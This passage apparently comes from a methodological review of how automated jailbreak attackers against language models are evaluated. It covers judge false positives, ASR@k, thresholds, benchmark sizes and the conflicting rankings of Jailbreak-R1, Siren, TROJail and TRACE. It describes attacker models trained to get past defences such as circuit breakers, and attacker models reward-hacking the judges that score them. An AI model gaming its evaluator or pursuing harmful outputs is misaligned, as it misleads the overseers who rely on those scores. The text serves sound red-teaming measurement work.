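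Counting clusters from a fixed number of attempts favours attackers that succeed often. Nearly all of Jailbreak-R1's 75 successes were unique. If that continued, it would reach 134 unique attacks after about 1,820 attempts, and further attempts might put it ahead. Jailbreak-R1 also hadn't trained against this target. The count depends on the clustering rule as well. In a separate comparison, one rule gave 78 clusters for Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes, while another, which looks for dense groups, gave eight. Stable-GFlowNet had the most clusters under every rule that Kwon and colleagues tried.

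Yun's team introduced the category measure because a GFlowNet's prompts could be far apart by cosine distance and yet mostly concern privacy. It is the share of prompt pairs whose two prompts belong to different harm categories. This share falls when prompts concentrate in one category, but it does not rise when they expose several unrelated weaknesses within that category.

Testing one attacker against a target retrained on another attacker's prompts comes closest to measuring what a developer needs to know. In Kwon and colleagues' test, Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.53% of the time against a target that had learned to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, while the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded 0.03% of the time against a target retrained on Stable-GFlowNet's. The ordinary GFlowNet had a slightly higher ASR against the original target, so its ASR did not show how many attacks it had missed.

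## How far measured successes and failures can be trusted

Whether to discard, rank or penalise failures depends partly on how far the judge's labels can be trusted.

Take the judge from the comparison with mathematics, which catches 90% of true successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. If an attacker succeeds in 2% of 10,000 attempts, the judge's records would look like this:

| | Recorded as success | Recorded as failure |
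|---|---|---|
| 200 true successes | 180 | 20 |
| 9,800 true failures | 196 | 9,604 |

Only 48% of the recorded successes are real, compared with 99.8% of the recorded failures. With this judge, the two labels would be equally reliable if about 32% of attacks truly succeeded, and roughly 95% of each would then be correct.

Early in training, failure labels are more accurate than success labels but carry less information. A recorded failure raises the chance that an attempt failed only from 98% to 99.8%, while a recorded success raises the chance that it worked from 2% to 48%. Ranking pairs a recorded success with a recorded failure, so errors in the success labels also affect the pairs. If the developer paired these attempts at random, about 52% of the pairs would contain two actual failures.

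### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

If the judge's errors are random, they don't change the average direction of on-policy training. Let r̂ be the recorded result, which is 1 with probability 0.90 for a true success and 0.02 for a true failure. Then

E[r̂ ∇log π] = 0.02 · E[∇log π] + 0.88 · E[r ∇log π] = 0.88 ∇p

because E[∇log π] is zero. The average update is 12% smaller and noisier, but it points the same way. This is equally true of an attacker that learns only from recorded failures.

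The errors do more damage when the pool is fixed. An attacker that perfectly imitated the 376 recorded successes would actually succeed only 48% of the time. If it then wrote new attempts and imitated the ones recorded as successes, its true success rate would rise to about 98%.

That recovery depends on the errors being random. If the judge misreads the same prompts every time, the false successes survive the second round, and the attacker stays at 48%. Penalising recorded failures wouldn't help, because the judge records the misread prompts as successes. Repeated errors therefore harm all three approaches.

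### When a good prompt draws a harmless response

An attempt can be correctly labeled a failure even though its prompt sometimes works. Suppose that 10% of an attacker's prompts work a fifth of the time and the rest never work, which again gives a success rate of 2%. Attempts with the working prompts would make up about 8% of all recorded failures, so penalizing failures would often make the attacker less likely to generate prompts worth keeping.

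The developer could try each prompt five times and penalise it only if all five attempts fail. This would halve the share of penalised prompts that work, to about 4%. But nearly 10% of the useless prompts would get at least one false success, so using the average of the five scores is safer.

He and colleagues removed most of the chance variation by setting the target's temperature to 0 in training and testing, so that the target always chooses the most likely next token. But at this setting, a prompt that would work in 40% of sampled responses may fail every time.

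### What a human annotator found

For *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, one of the researchers checked the judge, StrongREJECT, by hand. StrongREJECT scores refusals zero and grades other responses on how specific and convincing they are. For each combination of attack and target, the researcher labelled up to 100 responses that had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them.

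The paper reports that judges overstated the attack success rate by up to 213%. That figure is for the diffusion attacker without IHO training, against the target with circuit breakers. Its success rate was 36.7% according to the judge and 11.7% according to human labels, which match 22 and 7 of the 60 training goals. Only 65 responses had scored above 0.8, so the annotator labelled them all. At 128 attempts per goal, they would be fewer than 1% of the responses, but the false positives among them tripled the measured success rate.

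For the other combinations, Limbach and colleagues estimated a corrected rate:

corrected ASR = (1/B) · Σ [1 − (1 − p̂)^K]

The sum runs over the B goals, and K is the number of responses to a goal that scored above 0.8. p̂ is the weighted share of labelled responses that the annotator confirmed as harmful. If p̂ is 0.3, a goal with one response above 0.8 adds 0.3 to the sum, and a goal with ten adds 0.97.

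The formula treats errors as independent. If the target gave the same harmless answer ten times and the judge misread it each time, the goal would still add 0.97. Limbach's team notes that uncertainty about p̂ lowers the estimate on average, but that the result isn't a guaranteed lower bound because errors may be correlated and precision may differ between goals. With 100 labels, a p̂ of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell how often a second would have disagreed.

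The annotator looked only at responses that the judge had scored as harmful, so the check can't measure how many recorded failures were really successes. A developer would need to know this before penalising those failures.

The approach largely follows *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). According to Limbach and colleagues, that study found that standard judges fall to near-random accuracy when an attack or a different target changes the kind of text they assess. It also found that attacks relying on many samples, such as Best-of-N, benefit disproportionately from false positives. Limbach's team used a success threshold of 0.8 because a higher threshold reduces these errors.

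The threshold strongly affects measured success rates. At 0.5, six of the eight attacks tested against Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 100% of the held-out goals. At 0.8, the same six ranged from 60% to 97%. But a stricter threshold also misclassifies more real successes as failures, so a threshold that suits imitating successes may be too strict for penalizing failures.

### Training and testing with the same judge

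An attacker trained on a judge's scores can raise them by eliciting more harmful responses or ones that the judge overrates. If the same judge also grades the finished attacker, the reported success rate includes the responses it overrates. A second judge helps if it makes different errors.

Limbach and colleagues trained their attackers on StrongREJECT scores and also tested them with HarmBench's classifier. These are the success rates on held-out goals before and after IHO training:

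| Target | StrongREJECT (used in training) | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% → 90% | 90% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% → 97% | 95% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | 30% → 65% | 65% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% → 80% | 88% → 88% |
| Circuit breakers | 25% → 72% | 50% → 60% |
| Circuit breakers with detector | 20% → 57% | 30% → 35% |
| Latent adversarial training | 23% → 45% | 33% → 53% |
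| Continuous adversarial training | 23% → 53% | 28% → 53% |

The average gain is 33 points with StrongREJECT, the training judge, and about 10 with HarmBench's classifier. Attacks on the three undefended models had little room to improve under HarmBench's classifier, which already scored most goals as achieved before training. That doesn't explain circuit breakers, where the gain was 47 points with StrongREJECT but only 10 with HarmBench's classifier. Some of the difference may be real, since StrongREJECT also rewards detail, but some of it is probably reward hacking. For the two adversarially trained models, the gains were similar with both judges, so the attackers must have learned more than how to exploit one judge's weaknesses.

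He et al. used HarmBench's classifier both as the reward and as the main test, then graded the finished attackers again with GPT-4o and Llama Guard 4. TRACE remained well ahead of other methods. Its single-target version averaged 84.96% with HarmBench's classifier and 80.65% with GPT-4o. But under GPT-4o, Siren overtook TROJail, rising from 64.75% to 67.41% while TROJail fell from 69.97% to 62.41%. The gain of about four points from TRACE's failure-side credit was measured with the same judge used in training, and it is smaller than some of these shifts.

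A second judge can also have serious faults. When Limbach's team was choosing a judge, Llama Guard 4 gave high harm scores to gibberish from the model with circuit breakers, and another classifier counted empty responses as successes.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes early experiments in which the NVIDIA team rewarded an attacker directly with a rule-based detector for a single goal. These runs produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking than the final method, which reserved the detectors for testing.

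The detectors made mistakes in both directions. They could miss an attack that achieved its goal in an unexpected way or count an unfamiliar form of refusal as a success. On some goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the process that wrote their instructions had changed the goal, so the detector was checking for something they had not been asked to do. Training on those results with one baseline for the whole batch would teach the attacker to avoid prompts that might have done what its instructions asked.

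### What many attempts per goal conceal

At 512 attempts per goal, an attacker that succeeds 1% of the time has an ASR@512 of 1 − 0.99^512, or 99.4%. An attacker that never succeeds gets the same 99.4% if the judge wrongly marks 1% of its failures as successes.

| Rate of recorded success per attempt | ASR@10 | ASR@128 | ASR@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 12.0% | 40.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 72.4% | 99.4% |
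| 5% | 40.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that attempts are independent and goals are equally hard. They show why ASR@512 is a poor test of whether training on failures helps. If penalising failures raised an attacker's success rate per attempt from 1% to 20%, the attacker would need far fewer queries, but ASR@512 would rise by less than one percentage point.

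The false-positive rate depends on what the target writes, so a rate measured for one attacker may not hold for another. At the 0.8 threshold, StrongREJECT flagged none of the 51,200 responses to AmpleGCG's attacks on the model with circuit breakers. But the same judge wrongly flagged enough responses to the diffusion attacker to triple that attacker's measured success rate.

A single threshold also discards information. Limbach and colleagues give the example of four attempts at a goal that all score 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack fails, but it would succeed if the attempts scored 0.51, 0, 0 and 0. Their alternative measure, the expected volume under the surface (EVUS), averages success over all thresholds and all numbers of attempts up to the maximum. It gives 0.49 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. EVUS still depends on the judge's scores, so it doesn't remove false positives.

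A developer who has made m attempts at a goal, s of them successful, can calculate the expected result for any smaller number k without running more:

ASR@k = 1 − C(m − s, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in ten attempts, ASR@5 is 50%. The common shortcut 1 − (1 − s/m)^k gives 41%, which is too low. Averaging the exact result over goals gives the whole curve from ASR@1 upwards, so there is little reason to publish only its highest point.

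### Two papers with opposite rankings

A reader might compare Jailbreak-R1 with Siren in published tables to see whether reward training or preference training does better, but Xiong and colleagues and He and colleagues rank the two in opposite orders. Both teams tested them on HarmBench goals with HarmBench's classifier:

| Target and attacker | Xiong and colleagues, ASR@3, 200 goals | He and colleagues, ASR@1, 159 goals |
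|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Jailbreak-R1 | 68.67% | 45.91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Siren | 46.17% | 74.63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TROJail | 92.00% | 77.35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Jailbreak-R1 | 50.75% | 33.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Siren | 37.00% | 60.79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TROJail | 84.50% | 63.94% |

The number of attempts could explain the whole gap for Jailbreak-R1. If every goal were equally hard, an ASR@1 of 45.91% would give an ASR@3 of about 84%. Goals vary in difficulty, so the expected ASR@3 is lower, and 68.67% is plausible.

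The difference in the number of attempts can't explain Siren's results, because more attempts should raise the success rate, and Siren did much worse with three attempts than with one. The choice of goals can't explain them either. Siren's rates on Qwen2.5-7B correspond to success on about 92 of Xiong's 200 goals and 119 of He's 159. If the 159 goals are a subset of the 200, Siren achieved more goals within the subset than Xiong's team recorded for the full set.

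The TROJail results suggest that the two evaluations are otherwise similar. With three attempts allowed, He's team measured TROJail at 91.78% on Qwen2.5-7B and 83.65% on Llama-3.1-8B, within a point of Xiong's figures. So the conflicting Siren results probably come from how each team ran Siren. He's team used the released model with a limit of five turns, and another version or other attack settings could give a very different result.

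Changing the judge can also change a baseline's score substantially. When He's team replaced HarmBench's classifier with GPT-4o, Jailbreak-R1's score rose from 45.91% to 64.78% on the same target and benchmark. Even with the judge unchanged, their paper gives three values for TROJail's ASR@1 against Qwen2.5-7B on JailbreakBench: 78.18%, 81.13% and 83.64%.

### How many goals a comparison needs

The number of goals needed to tell success rates p₁ and p₂ apart is approximately

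n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for each attacker, again with an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level. Telling 75% from 70% takes about 1,250 independent goals per attacker.

Common benchmarks have too few goals to reliably show small differences between attackers. HarmBench's standard set has 200 goals, StrongREJECT has 313 and JailbreakBench has 100. Xiong and colleagues removed goals that overlapped with their training data or with another benchmark, which left 288 from StrongREJECT and 55 from JailbreakBench. With 200 goals per attacker and a baseline success rate of 70%, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. With 55 goals, the minimum rises to about 20 points.

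Repeated attempts at the same goal add less information than attempts at new goals, because a goal that is easy on one attempt tends to be easy on the next. If the correlation between attempts at a goal is 0.5, 477 attempts (three at each of 159 goals) give about as much information as 240 independent attempts.

Testing both attackers on the same goals and analysing the differences helps more. If the attackers get different results on 15% of goals, about 470 shared goals are enough to detect a five-point difference. He et al. used this paired analysis to compare TRACE with TROJail on three benchmarks with 414 goals in total. On HarmBench with Qwen2.5-7B, the version of TRACE trained on two targets led by 11.5 points, with a margin of error of 4.8. On the 55 JailbreakBench goals, it led by 9.1 points, with a margin of 8.5.

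Testing on more goals can't compensate for too few training runs. If the success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of five points, detecting a five-point difference between methods takes about 16 runs of each, however many goals the test includes.

### What to report when training on failures

A study that claims a benefit from training on failures should report:

- the threshold for failure, and how many of the failures were refusals, drift, incoherent text or the attacker's own refusals
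- the weight of failures in training, and the result for an attacker trained on the successes from the same pool with the same number of queries
- the judge used for the reward, the different judge used for the test, and the results from both
- human labels from at least two annotators for both recorded successes and recorded failures, with extra labels for failures that scored just below the threshold, where missed successes are most likely
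- the target's temperature, and how many responses each prompt received
- ASR@1 and the curve up to the largest k, alongside the number of unique attacks among successes that annotators confirmed
- the number of goals and training runs, with a confidence interval for the difference between attackers on the same goals
- the exact version of each baseline, with its limits on attempts and turns
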